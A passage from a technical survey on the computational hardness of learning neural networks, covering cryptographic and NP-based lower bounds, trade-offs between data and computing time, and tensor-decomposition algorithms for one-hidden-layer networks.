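*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that this extra difficulty disappears if each weight must have a polynomial number of bits. Training ReLU networks is then NP-complete at any depth, because a computer can evaluate the network exactly and check the fit. But in deep networks whose activation is a polynomial such as t², repeated squaring doubles the number of digits at each layer. With a specially designed loss function, training these networks is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian et al.) proves that fitting ReLU networks remains hard even with binary weights, although fast algorithms exist in some cases with few inputs and narrow layers.

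### Why prediction can be easier than fitting

If fitting a training set is hard, so is proper learning. Suppose a proper learner draws its data uniformly from a hard training set of n examples and must reach an error below 1/n. Each example has probability 1/n, so the learner's predictor must get all of them right. A fast proper learner would therefore solve the fitting problem quickly.

An improper learner can avoid the difficulty, and the 1988 paper by Blum and Rivest contains an example. Suppose the output neuron computes XOR, so the label is 1 when exactly one of the two hidden neurons outputs 1. Blum and Rivest state that training this network is also NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But the XOR of two thresholds depends only on the sign of a product of two linear functions, and this product is quadratic in the inputs. A single threshold neuron that also receives all products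 of pairs of inputs can therefore fit any data that the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights. With d = 100, this neuron has about 5,000 inputs, so it needs more data, but still a moderate amount.

Fitting also becomes easy if the network is large enough. A network with about as many ReLUs as examples can fit any labels on distinct inputs. One construction projects the inputs onto a direction along which they all have different positions, then joins the labels by straight lines, with one ReLU for each bend. This takes almost no time and works equally well on random labels, so a perfect fit of this kind is not evidence that the network will predict well.

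The hard training sets are also artificial. Blum and Rivest's examples encode a puzzle, and their labels need not come from any three-neuron network. But in noiseless PAC learning, a network in the class generates the labels. A proof that prediction itself is hard must use such labels and let the learner output any predictor that is quick to evaluate.

### Learning to decrypt

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found an argument of this kind in the late 1980s. It uses a public-key cipher, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Suppose that each message is a single bit, that a class H contains the decryption function for every private key, and that a fast learner for H exists. An eavesdropper could then read an intercepted ciphertext as follows:

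1. Pick many random bits and encrypt each one with the public key. Each ciphertext, together with its bit, is a labelled example of the decryption function.
2. Run the learner on these examples.
3. Apply the resulting predictor to the intercepted ciphertext.

The argument covers improper learners because the eavesdropper only needs to evaluate the predictor. It also covers every polynomial number of examples, because the eavesdropper can produce as many as the learner needs. If the cipher is secure, H is intractable to learn.

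Even a weak predictor is enough to break the cipher. *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2009) shows that if a predictor is right with probability 1/2 + 1/d^c, for some constant c, and decryption errors are rare enough, the eavesdropper can use it to tell encryptions of 1 from encryptions of 0 with an advantage of about 2/d^c.

Kearns and Valiant used ciphers based on number theory, such as RSA. Decryption in these ciphers raises a number to a large power modulo another number, which seems to require several layers of threshold neurons. A hardness proof for one hidden layer needed a cipher with simpler decryption.

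### Intersections of halfspaces

A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a hyperplane, so a single threshold neuron can recognise it. An intersection of k halfspaces contains the inputs that satisfy all k conditions. To compute it with one hidden layer, give each halfspace its own hidden neuron h_i. The output neuron then checks whether

h_1 + … + h_k > k − 1/2.

For example, the conditions x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 1 describe a triangle. At the point (0.2, 0.3) all three hidden neurons output 1, and their sum of 3 exceeds 2.5. At (0.8, 0.5) the third condition fails, so the sum is 2. The construction also works with ReLUs if the inputs are bits and the weights are integers. The difference max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is 0 for every integer t ≤ 0 and 1 for every integer t ≥ 1, so two ReLUs can replace each threshold neuron.

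Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of d^c halfspaces are intractable to learn for every constant c > 0, if certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors. One of their results uses a cipher by Oded Regev whose security rests on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret vector from noisy linear equations modulo a number p. A fast learner would break the cipher and so solve LWE. By Regev's theorem, it would also give a fast quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any m-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about m^1.5. The learner would only need to break the cipher for typical keys, because Regev's proof links random keys to the hardest lattices.

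The private key in this cipher is a vector s of numbers modulo p, and a ciphertext is a vector a and a number b. To decrypt, the holder of the key computes b − a·s modulo p. The message was 0 if the result is near 0, and 1 if it is near p/2. For a fixed key, decrypting amounts to computing a weighted sum S of the ciphertext's bits and checking where S lies between multiples of p.

In a toy example, the modulus is 10 and S lies between 0 and 20. Decryption outputs 1 if S lies outside all three of the intervals 0 to 2, 8 to 12 and 18 to 20, and 0 otherwise. S lies outside the interval from 8 to 12 exactly when (S − 10)² > 4, and the other two conditions have the same form. In general, decryption is an AND of polynomially many quadratic conditions. Each becomes a halfspace if the input also lists the products of all pairs of bits.

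This gives an intersection of many halfspaces. Klivans and Sherstov then add dummy inputs, which leave the halfspaces unchanged but raise d until the number of halfspaces is only d^c. For c = 0.1, a problem with 10,000 halfspaces would need 10^40 inputs. This growth is still polynomial for a fixed c, but the example shows that the theorem is far from applying to networks of practical size.

### Samples with random labels

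Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz showed how to prove that learning is hard without using a cipher. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* considers a large sample that either is fitted perfectly by some member of H or has labels that are random coin flips. If these two cases are hard to tell apart, then H has no fast learner, because a fast learner could be used to distinguish them. The learner is trained on examples drawn from the sample, and its predictor's error is measured on the whole sample. The error will be small if a member of H fits the data and large if the labels are random, since no predictor that the learner can produce will fit random labels well, whatever its form.

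This follows from a counting argument. Suppose the learner reads 1,000 examples of 101 bits each, label included. Once its internal random choices are fixed, it can produce at most 2^101,000 different predictors. On a sample with a million random labels, a given predictor has an error below 1/4 with probability at most e^(−125,000), by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying this bound by the number of predictors shows that the chance that any of them does this well is below e^(−54,000).

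The hard samples come from random constraint problems. A satisfiable list of constraints becomes a sample that a member of H fits, and a random list becomes one with random labels. The requirements are weaker than in cryptography, because a cipher must be secure against every attacker under the same distribution of keys, whereas a hardness proof can use a different bad distribution for each learner. *On Learning vs. Refutation* later proved a converse: a fast method for refuting random labels gives a fast PAC learner. In principle, then, the method applies whenever no fast PAC learner exists, but it still needs believable assumptions.

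Daniely and colleagues concluded from their original conjecture that intersections of halfspaces are intractable to learn once the number of halfspaces grows with d, however slowly. Since that conjecture was refuted, proofs have had to make stronger assumptions to use fewer halfspaces. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) needs only slightly more than log log d halfspaces, but it assumes that quantum algorithms take exponential time on the lattice problems, whereas Klivans and Sherstov assume only that they take more than polynomial time.

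| Halfspaces in d dimensions | Improper learning, arbitrary inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Linear programming |
| 2 | Open | No fast algorithm and little evidence of hardness |
| Any number that grows with d | Intractable | Certain very simple pseudorandom generators exist |
| Growing faster than log log d | Intractable | Lattice problems take exponential time, even for quantum computers |
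| Growing faster than log d | Intractable | Random 3-SAT formulas are hard to refute, in a strengthened form |
| d^c for a constant c > 0 | Intractable | Lattice problems take more than polynomial time, even for quantum computers |

Tiegel also gives an unconditional lower bound for statistical query learners. To learn k halfspaces, they must either make exponentially many queries or obtain answers accurate to within d^(−Ω(k)). Estimating averages that accurately from data takes about d^(Ω(k)) examples, so the bound is nontrivial even when k is a constant. Linear programming can learn the instances in Tiegel's lower bounds in time d^(O(k)), which is polynomial for two halfspaces, so proving that two halfspaces are hard to learn would take a different construction.

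### The barrier to using NP-hardness

All these results for improper learners assume more than P ≠ NP. This includes the results based on lattice problems, which are unlikely to be NP-hard at the approximation factors that cryptographers use. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao explain in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* why the stronger assumptions have been so difficult to avoid.

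The natural way to prove that learning is NP-hard would be to turn a logical formula into a program that generates labelled examples. If the formula is satisfiable, some small circuit computes the labels, and otherwise none does. Running a fast learner on the examples would then show whether the formula is satisfiable. As far as Applebaum and colleagues knew, every earlier NP-hardness proof for proper learning had this form. They proved that a reduction of this kind from an NP-complete problem to improper learning of circuits would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP, to its second level.

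More flexible reductions may use the learner's predictor in further computations, but their example generator, which turns a random seed r into an input x and a label y, must be fast. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast algorithm can usually find a seed that produces x and run the generator on it to get y. This predicts the labels without a learner, so the reduction would solve typical formulas by itself. A reduction of this kind with a constant number of rounds would therefore show that any NP problem that is hard on average yields a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough in cryptography.

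The barrier also applies to agnostic learning, but it does not cover reductions with unlimited rounds. It leaves open whether P ≠ NP implies that learning is hard. If one-way functions exist, learning circuits is hard and the implication holds trivially. Blanc and colleagues avoided the barrier in 2025 by considering only learners that use a limited number of examples.

### Inputs chosen to be hard

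In all these proofs for improper learners, the input distribution is part of the construction. Klivans and Sherstov's inputs are ciphertexts together with the products of all pairs of their bits. A ciphertext of 100 bits gives an input of 5,050 bits, but at most 2^100 of the 2^5,050 possible inputs occur. Including the products means that part of the decryption is already computed in the input. This is necessary because Regev's decryption function contains parity as a special case, and Klivans and Sherstov note that no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces computes parity on the ciphertext bits alone.

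These theorems do not rule out an algorithm that succeeds only on Gaussian or uniform inputs. Michael Kharitonov proved a hardness result for uniformly random inputs in 1993, but it applied to threshold networks with more layers. Comparable theorems for small ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs came only in the 2020s.

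## How extra data can save computing time, 1989 to 2025

In the cryptographic proofs, an eavesdropper can produce unlimited examples and still cannot learn to decrypt. Other learning problems may become easier as the sample grows. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that the VC dimension determines how many examples are needed to learn a class when computing time does not matter. They ended by suggesting there may be "interesting general trade-offs" between the sample size and the effort needed to find a hypothesis that fits the data.

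Rules made of three conjunctions appear to show a trade-off between data and computing time, but nobody has proved that every fast learner needs as much data as the known one. Proving such a trade-off requires a fast algorithm for large samples and a proof that learning from small ones is hard. The hardness proof cannot also apply to large samples, so it cannot simply reuse a cipher that stays secure however much data is available.

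### Hiding a short key in many labels

Decatur, Goldreich and Ron gave the first such proof in *Computational Sample Complexity* (1997). Their simplest construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a secret key of d bits into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from coin tosses. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The string has p(d) bits, where p is any polynomial with p(d) ≥ d. The construction divides the 2^d possible inputs into p(d) groups of about equal size and labels every input in group i with the i-th bit of the string. Each key gives one function in the class.

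A learner with unlimited time can try all 2^d keys, so by the finite-class bound it needs only on the order of d/ε examples. A fast learner cannot use the fact that the labels come from a short key. Suppose a fraction 1 − 4ε of the examples come from a single group and the rest are spread evenly over the other groups. A sample of 0.1p(d)/ε examples contains only about 0.4p(d) from the other groups, so more than half of the bits remain unseen. The fast learner can only guess those bits, and its error exceeds ε. With 10p(d)/ε examples, it can record each group's bit in a table.

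For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and p(d) = d³, slow search needs about 720 examples, while the fast learner needs between 1 million and 100 million.

A second construction works for uniformly random inputs. A pseudorandom function labels half of the inputs, and a small share of the others reveal bits of its encoded key. A slow search can find the key from the pseudorandom labels alone, but a fast learner needs a sample large enough to include enough of the encoded key. The key is encoded so that a small fraction of the encoded bits contains no information about it. Making the key bits rarer can widen the gap by any polynomial factor.

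Label noise can also create a gap. If all labels are correct, both fast and slow learners can learn one class from order d³/ε examples. If noise flips a quarter of the labels at random, slow learners still need only order d³/ε, but Decatur and colleagues proved that fast learners need order d⁴/ε².

### Decision lists and imperfect labels

Servedio (1998), in *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, found gaps among much simpler functions. A decision list checks conditions in a fixed order and outputs the label for the first one that holds. If each condition depends on one variable, a single threshold neuron can compute the list. Its weights halve from each condition to the next, so the first condition that holds outweighs all the later ones combined.

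In Servedio's class, some inputs contain the target's secret key, scrambled by a one-way permutation, a one-way function that only rearranges the strings of each length. The label of each such input reveals one bit of an encoded version of the key. All other inputs have label 0. A slow learner can unscramble the key from one positive example, so order 1/ε examples are enough. A fast learner must collect the revealed bits. For any fixed τ > 0, there is such a class on which a fast learner needs at least order d^(1−τ)/ε examples, and order d/ε are enough. If each condition may combine up to j variables, the gap grows to order 1/ε examples for a slow learner and d^j/ε for a fast one.

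These constructions require the class to contain a perfect predictor. In *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012) proved the first trade-off for agnostic learning, which has no such requirement. Each input consists of two strings, r and s, of d/2 bits each. The label is 1 if r and the unscrambled version of s are both 1 at an odd number of positions. Each predictor in the class computes this label for one particular s and guesses at random for every other s. The best predictor is therefore the one for the most common s.

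- With order 1/ε² examples, a slow learner can identify a value of s that is common enough and unscramble it by exhaustive search.
- With order d/ε² examples, a fast learner can treat the examples with that s as linear equations in the bits of the unscrambled string. Gaussian elimination then predicts the label for almost every new r, without unscrambling s.
- With order log d examples, no polynomial-time learner succeeds if one-way permutations exist. An attacker who knows only s could invent the labels at random, and all of them would be right with probability 1/d^c for some constant c. A learner that succeeded on so few examples would thus help the attacker to invert the permutation.

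The proof leaves open what a fast learner can do with a sample between log d and d.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called their problem synthetic and listed more natural candidates, for which they had fast algorithms but no proof that fast learning needs more data. One candidate is predicting which of two items ranks higher, almost as well as the best ranking of d items does. Searching all d! rankings needs order d log d/ε² examples, while a fast method that treats each pair separately needs order d²/ε². Elad Hazan, Satyen Kale and Shai Shalev-Shwartz later removed most of this apparent gap with a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only order d log³ d/ε² examples. Better algorithms could also shrink the gaps for the other candidates.

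Extra data can also save computing time in learning a single neuron with a smooth sigmoid activation whose slope is at most L. Slow search needs on the order of L²/ε² examples, while the faster method's sample size and running time are both exp(O(L log(L/ε))). For L = 3 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to one, slow search needs 900 examples but about 10^1,329 steps, and the faster method needs about 27,000 examples and 27,000 steps.

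### Halfspaces over sparse inputs

A year later, *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) gave the first proven trade-off for a natural class. Its inputs have d coordinates, of which at most three are nonzero, and each nonzero coordinate is 1 or −1. Sparse inputs arise, for example, when a system chooses an advertisement based on a search query, because every English word is a coordinate but a query contains only a few. The learner must do almost as well as the best halfspace, even if no halfspace fits all the data. If one does, linear programming solves the problem.

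The table gives the sample sizes for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Sample size | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| d/ε² | 100,000 | Enough for slow search, but too few for any fast learner if random 3-SAT formulas are hard to refute |
| d^1.499/ε² | 3.1 million | Still too few for any fast learner, under a stronger assumption |
| d²/ε² | 100 million | Enough for a polynomial-time algorithm |
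| d³/ε² | 100 billion | Enough to record the majority label of every possible input |

When each input has at most two nonzero coordinates, a case that includes the ranking problem, a fast learner needs only on the order of d log³ d/ε² examples, so the large gap first appears at three nonzero coordinates.

The proof turns logical constraints into examples. A constraint might require at least two of the statements "x₂ is false", "x₃ is true" and "x₆ is true" to hold. The corresponding input has −1 in position 2 and 1 in positions 3 and 6, and its label is 1. The proof then reverses all the signs, including the label's, with probability 1/2. If true is written as 1 and false as −1, an assignment satisfies the constraint exactly when the halfspace with those values as weights labels the example correctly.

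The rest of the proof applies the same authors' random-label test to a learner trained on about 1% of the constraints. The learner's error is only slightly above 1/4 if some assignment satisfies nearly three quarters of all the constraints, and close to 1/2 if the constraints are random, so a threshold of 3/8 separates the two cases. Under a 2002 conjecture by Uriel Feige, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these cases when the number of constraints is proportional to d.

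A learner with more examples could see most of the constraints and memorise their labels, even if the labels were random. Proving that fast learning fails with larger samples therefore requires formulas with more constraints, but extra constraints also make random formulas easier to recognise. A known algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas that have on the order of d^1.5 constraints, so this argument cannot extend past that number. Daniely and colleagues conjectured that a fast learner needs only on the order of d^1.5/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

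### A trade-off from NP-hardness

All these proofs assume that some problem is hard on typical random instances. The same is true of many gaps elsewhere in statistics, where Maleki and colleagues describe reductions from puzzles such as finding a large hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Blanc and colleagues instead started from worst-case hardness. Their 2025 theorem covers every polynomial p with p(d) ≥ d. For each one, it gives a class of VC dimension 1 on inputs of about d bits, with three properties:

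1. A slow learner succeeds with O(1/ε) examples in time 2^(O(p(d))).
2. A fast learner succeeds with O(p(d)/ε) examples in time O(p(d)/ε).
3. Suppose a learner reaches a certain constant error from m examples in time t. A randomised algorithm can then solve every problem whose solutions take at most order p(d) steps to check. Its running time is 2^(O(m)) · t log t, multiplied by a polynomial in p(d).

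When p(d) = d and m is of order log d, the factor 2^(O(m)) is polynomial in d. This version of the result therefore assumes only that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all of NP.

In the version based on satisfiability, each logical formula φ defines a target function f_φ. If φ has a satisfying assignment, an error-correcting code turns the first one in dictionary order into a string a constant factor longer. A decoder can recover the assignment from this string even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong. The function f_φ takes inputs of the form (ψ, i), where ψ is a formula and i is a position in the string. If ψ = φ, the label is the i-th bit of the string. For every other formula, it is 0. If φ has no satisfying assignment, f_φ is 0 everywhere.

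Suppose φ requires x₁ to be false and at least one of x₁ and x₂ to be true. The satisfying assignment is 01. A toy code that repeats each bit three times turns it into 000111, so the label of (φ, 5) is 1 and the label of (φ, 2) is 0.

A slow learner needs only one example with label 1, because the input contains φ. It uses brute force to find the satisfying assignment, which determines the whole function. If label 1 has probability at least ε, the chance of seeing none in m examples is at most e^(−εm). For ε = 0.1, that chance is below 1% after 47 examples, whatever the length of the formula. If label 1 has probability below ε, always predicting 0 has error below ε, which is accurate enough.

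The fast learner predicts 1 for every input it has seen with label 1 and 0 for all others, without solving the formula. The target has O(d) inputs with label 1, so this procedure can produce at most 2^(O(d)) different predictors. The finite-class bound then shows that O(d/ε) examples are enough.

To prove that a small sample is not enough, Blanc and colleagues use the learner to decide whether a given formula φ is satisfiable:

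1. Choose m random positions i and form the inputs (φ, i).
2. Try all 2^m ways of labelling them, and run the learner on each.
3. Evaluate the resulting predictor at every position, and decode the string of predictions into an assignment.
4. Check whether the assignment satisfies φ.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the labellings is correct. Given that labelling, the learner probably predicts most of the encoded bits correctly, and the decoder repairs the remaining errors. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the final check, so the procedure never accepts. The procedure takes about 2^m times as long as the learner.

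Guessing the labels also lets the proof avoid the barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao. A fast generator cannot label these inputs correctly without a satisfying assignment. Random labels match no member of the class in the long run, but a batch of m random labels is correct with probability 2^(−m). With order log d examples, a polynomial number of attempts is enough. With order d examples, guessing the labels takes exponential time, as trying all the assignments does, so the reduction fails at the sample size where the fast learner begins to work.

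The strongest version states that, for some constant δ > 0, a learner with δd examples still needs 2^(Ω(d)) time. It assumed ETH for randomised algorithms, which the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute too. But the reduction is still valid, so any lower bound that still holds for satisfiability gives a trade-off between data and computing time. For instance, if satisfiability takes 2^(Ω(√d)) time, then a learner with at most a small multiple of √d examples also needs 2^(Ω(√d)) time.

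Larger gaps require the further assumption that some problem whose solutions can be checked in p(d) steps takes time exponential in p(d) to solve. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not automatically refute this assumption, because standard translations of such a problem into 3-SAT produce order p(d) log p(d) variables, and a small saving in the exponent may not offset the extra logarithmic factor. The assumption also gives a gap for uniformly random inputs, where slow search needs O(d/ε) examples and fast learners need order p(d).

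Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if every problem in NP had a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, empirical risk minimisation would be fast for almost every commonly studied class. The theorem also gives a converse. If some problem in NP has no such algorithm, then there is a class that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension.

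The theorem is not about neural networks, and its class is artificial, like the others in these proofs except the sparse halfspaces. A network with one hidden layer can compute any f_φ by using one threshold neuron to detect each input with label 1. The lower bound therefore also holds for the class of all networks of that size, but under cryptographic assumptions that class is already intractable for every polynomial sample size. The fast learner does not work for this larger class, because it relies on the target being 0 on almost every input. A trade-off for networks requires a narrower model in which some fast learner exists, such as networks that depend on only a few directions of a Gaussian input.

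## Polynomial-time training by tensor decomposition, 2015 to 2021

The slow step in Barron's greedy method is the search for each neuron's d input weights. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) replaced this search with an average over the examples, followed by routine linear algebra. Its algorithm trains a network with one hidden layer in polynomial time and has a risk bound. The learner must know the distribution of the inputs, and the guarantee covers only networks whose hidden weight vectors differ enough from one another.

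### From labels to a tensor

The labels come from a network

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kσ(w_k·x + b_k) + c,

where σ is a sigmoidal activation, every w_j has length 1 and every bias b_j lies between −1 and 1. In the basic version y is 0 or 1, and f(x) is the probability of a 1.

The algorithm transforms each input with a *score function*, which depends only on the input density p. The third-order score function is

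S₃(x) = −∇³p(x)/p(x),

where ∇³ stands for all d³ third derivatives. S₃(x) is therefore a tensor of order three, an array of numbers with three indices where a matrix has two. For standard Gaussian inputs, its entry at three different positions is the product of those coordinates, such as x₁x₂x₅. Repeated positions bring a correction. The entry at position (1, 1, 1), for instance, is x₁³ − 3x₁, the Hermite polynomial of degree 3.

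Multiplying the score by the label and averaging reveals the hidden weights:

1. The density cancels, so E[y S₃(x)] = −∫ f(x) ∇³p(x) dx.
2. Integrating by parts three times moves the derivatives from p to f and changes the sign each time, which gives E[∇³f(x)]. This step requires p to fade out smoothly at the edge of its range.
3. By the chain rule, each derivative of σ(w_j·x + b_j) brings out one factor of w_j.

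The result is

E[y S₃(x)] = λ₁ w₁⊗w₁⊗w₁ + … + λ_k w_k⊗w_k⊗w_k, with λ_j = a_j E[σ‴(w_j·x + b_j)].

Each entry of the rank-one tensor w⊗w⊗w is a product of three coordinates of w. The nonlinearity σ now affects only the coefficients λ_j. It can even be a step function, because only the average of its third derivative σ‴ has to exist.

Second derivatives would give a similar sum of matrices w_j⊗w_j, but a matrix does not determine its components. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients 1 give the identity matrix, and so does every other pair of perpendicular unit vectors. These pairs give different third-order tensors. The entry at position (1, 1, 1) is 1 for the original pair and about 0.71 for the pair turned 45 degrees clockwise. In general, a third-order tensor determines its components if the vectors w_j are linearly independent.

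### The algorithm

1. *Average.* Compute T = (1/n) Σ y_i S₃(x_i) over the examples, and the corresponding second-order matrix.
2. *Whiten.* Use the matrix to find coordinates in which the k components are perpendicular. This shrinks the d × d × d tensor to k × k × k.
3. *Decompose.* Find the components one at a time by power iteration, subtract each from the tensor, and convert them back to the original coordinates. They are the estimates of the w_j.
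4. *Find the biases* with a Fourier method.
5. *Find the output weights* by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

Power iteration starts from a vector u, multiplies the tensor by u along two of its three indices, rescales the resulting vector to length 1 and repeats. If the perpendicular components are v_j with coefficients μ_j, one step turns u into a multiple of

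Σ μ_j (v_j·u)² v_j.

Each step squares the overlap with every component, so the largest soon dominates. For two components with equal coefficients and initial overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the overlaps grows from 1.3 to about 100 in four steps and to about 10,000 in five.

For Gaussian inputs, the algorithm does not have to store the tensor T. Multiplying T by a unit vector u along two indices gives the average of y[(u·x)²x − x − 2(u·x)u], which can be computed directly from the data in about nd operations.

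The Fourier step divides each label by the input density p(x), multiplies it by a wave and averages the results. Because of the division, the average estimates the Fourier transform of f. A single neuron varies only along w_j, so its transform is zero at every frequency that is not parallel to w_j. The algorithm isolates that neuron by using frequencies that point almost exactly along the estimated w_j. Changing the bias b_j shifts the neuron's waves, so the algorithm can compute b_j from their phase.

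Janzamin and colleagues also describe an alternative that uses Barron's greedy method. Once the weight vectors are available, the algorithm only has to choose a bias and an output weight for each new neuron, and a grid search over two numbers takes little computing time.

### The sample bound

The theorem guarantees a risk of at most order ε², so ε is a root-mean-square error here. The table gives the number of examples each step needs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

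| Step | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Estimate each w_j to within η | Y² V₃ (λ̃_max/λ̃_min)⁴ s_max² / (λ_min² s_min⁶ η²) |
| Make power iteration converge | Y² V₃ (λ̃_max/λ̃_min)³ k / (λ_min² s_min⁶) |
| Keep the whitening error small | Y² V₂^1.5 / (V₃^0.5 λ̃_min² s_min³) |
| Estimate the Fourier average to within η′ | ζ / (ψη′²) |
| Fit the output weights | L k ‖β‖² (1 + τ²) / ε² |

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix with columns w₁, …, w_k, and λ_min is the smallest |λ_j|. The λ̃_j are the coefficients of the second-order matrix, with σ″ in place of σ‴. V₃ measures the size of the score function S₃(x). It is the average norm of M₃M₃ᵀ, where M₃ is S₃(x) flattened into a d × d² matrix. V₂ is the same average for the second-order score. Y bounds the labels, L is the steepest slope of σ, β contains the output weights and the constant c, and τ²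 is the noise level. Ridge regression also requires n to exceed the product of its effective dimension, which is at most about k, and the square of a constant that bounds the influence of any single example.

An error of η in every weight vector adds at most order kη² to the risk, if the other quantities stay constant. A risk of ε² therefore requires η² to be about ε²/k, and the first row becomes

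n of order (k/ε²) · V₃ · s_max²/s_min⁶.

The Fourier row needs more caution. In that row, ζ is the integral of f over the input region and ψ is the lowest density in that region. With d = 100, the standard Gaussian density at a typical distance of 10 from the origin is about 10^−62. The required accuracy η′ depends on the surface area of the set of frequencies, which also changes exponentially with d. The theorem's bound is polynomial in each of these parameters, but the theorem does not show that together they stay polynomial in d. The greedy alternative avoids dividing by p.

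### Why the bound exceeds the parameter count

Barron's estimation error, of order (kd/n) log n, falls to ε² with about kd/ε² examples. For Gaussian inputs, V₃ is of order d³, so with well-conditioned weights the tensor bound is of order kd³/ε². For a network with d = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, Barron's estimate gives about 100,000 examples and the tensor bound gives about a billion, 10,000 times as many.

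Much of the excess comes from the analysis. The proof uses a matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average of random matrices deviates from its mean. The bound depends on the norm of the average of M₃M₃ᵀ, but the proof substitutes the average of the norm, which is larger. For standard Gaussian inputs, the norm of the average is exactly (d + 1)(d + 2), or about d², so this substitution alone accounts for a factor of about d.

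The proof also bounds the error in all d³ entries of the tensor, although power iteration runs only on the whitened k × k × k tensor. With d = 100 and k = 10, the whitened tensor has a thousand entries instead of a million. Finding the k-dimensional space that contains the weights is a matrix problem, which needs much less data than estimating the full tensor.

A 2017 algorithm by Kai Zhong and colleagues, which refines a tensor estimate by gradient descent, avoids the factor d³. According to *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2018), the number of examples it needs is d · log(1/ε) times a polynomial in k, if k is at most d. The guarantee applies to smooth activations and noiseless labels, and the polynomial in k may be much larger than the factor k in the parameter count.

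Some dependence on the singular values may be unavoidable. For two weight vectors at right angles, s_max²/s_min⁶ is 1. It rises to 12 at an angle of 60 degrees and to about 570,000 at 10 degrees. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, proved that the data and time needed to recover the weights must grow at least in proportion to the condition number s_max/s_min. At 10 degrees that ratio is only about 11, so the two bounds are far apart. Predicting the network's output can also be easier than recovering its weights, because different pairs of nearly parallel neurons may compute almost the same function.

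### What the assumptions exclude

- **A known, smooth input density.** This excludes most natural data, such as photographs, unless the learner can first estimate the density. Janzamin and colleagues suggest experiments in which the researcher chooses the inputs, such as drug trials. The condition also excludes inputs made of bits, and with them the ciphertexts of the cryptographic proofs. For such inputs, the problem would include learning parity functions from noisy labels, which specialists believe to be hard.
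- **Linearly independent weight vectors.** This excludes networks with more neurons than inputs. For wider networks, the algorithm can use a sixth-order tensor and treat each pair of indices as one. The vectors w_j⊗w_j must then be linearly independent, which allows k up to order d². At d = 100, however, a sixth-order tensor has 10^12 entries.
- **Non-vanishing coefficients λ_j.** If the average of σ‴ is zero for some neuron, that neuron disappears from the tensor. Linear and quadratic activations always fail. A step neuron disappears under standard Gaussian inputs if its bias is exactly 1 or −1, and a ReLU disappears if its bias is 0.
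- **A symmetric activation, with σ(t) = 1 − σ(−t).** The tensor does not reveal the sign of w_j, because reversing both w_j and λ_j leaves it unchanged. For symmetric activations, the output weight and the constant c can correct a wrong sign. A ReLU leaves a linear term behind, since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t.

### Targets outside the network class

Janzamin and colleagues also extended their guarantee to functions that no k-neuron network computes exactly. If the algorithm's conditions hold and the inputs have length at most r, the risk is at most

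constant × r²C_f² (1/√k + δ)² + constant × ε².

The first term is Barron's approximation error. The number δ measures how far σ is from a step function, and is zero for step neurons.

The theorem requires C_f to be small, because the approximation error also distorts the tensor. Let f_k be the network from Barron's theorem. The learner sees labels from f, so its tensor differs from the tensor of f_k by E[(f_k − f)S₃(x)]. More data cannot remove this difference. The proof bounds it by the root-mean-square size of f_k − f, which is of order rC_f/√k for step neurons, times that of S₃(x). For standard Gaussian inputs r is about √d and S₃(x) has size about d^1.5. Power iteration tolerates an error of order λ_min/√k, so the condition becomes

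C_f ≤ constant × λ_min s_min³ (λ̃_min/λ̃_max)^1.5 / d²,

up to logarithms. At d = 100, C_f may therefore be at most about 10^−4 times λ_min even if everything else is favourable. Three further conditions have a similar form, and two of them become stricter as the target error falls.

Scaling down the target does not help meet this condition. The coefficients λ_j are proportional to the output weights of f_k, which are at most 2C_f, so dividing f by 1,000 divides both sides of the inequality by 1,000. Since λ_min is at most a constant times C_f and s_min is at most 1, the inequality requires d² to be smaller than a constant times logarithms. For standard Gaussian inputs, the theorem therefore covers no target once d is large. Janzamin and colleagues give smooth mixtures of Gaussian bumps as an example that meets the condition, but their calculation treats the smallest output weight as separate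 from C_f. A sharper estimate of the distortion might make the approach work, since the proof assumes that the approximation error lines up with the score function as badly as possible. The current theorem does not show that Barron's risk bound can be achieved in polynomial time.

### Extending the method to ReLU networks

For networks that do generate their own labels, later work removed several of the restrictions. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, began by explaining how tensors enter ordinary training. Take Gaussian inputs and unit weight vectors without biases, and let the learner's network have weight vectors v_j and output weights c_j. Its risk under squared error is

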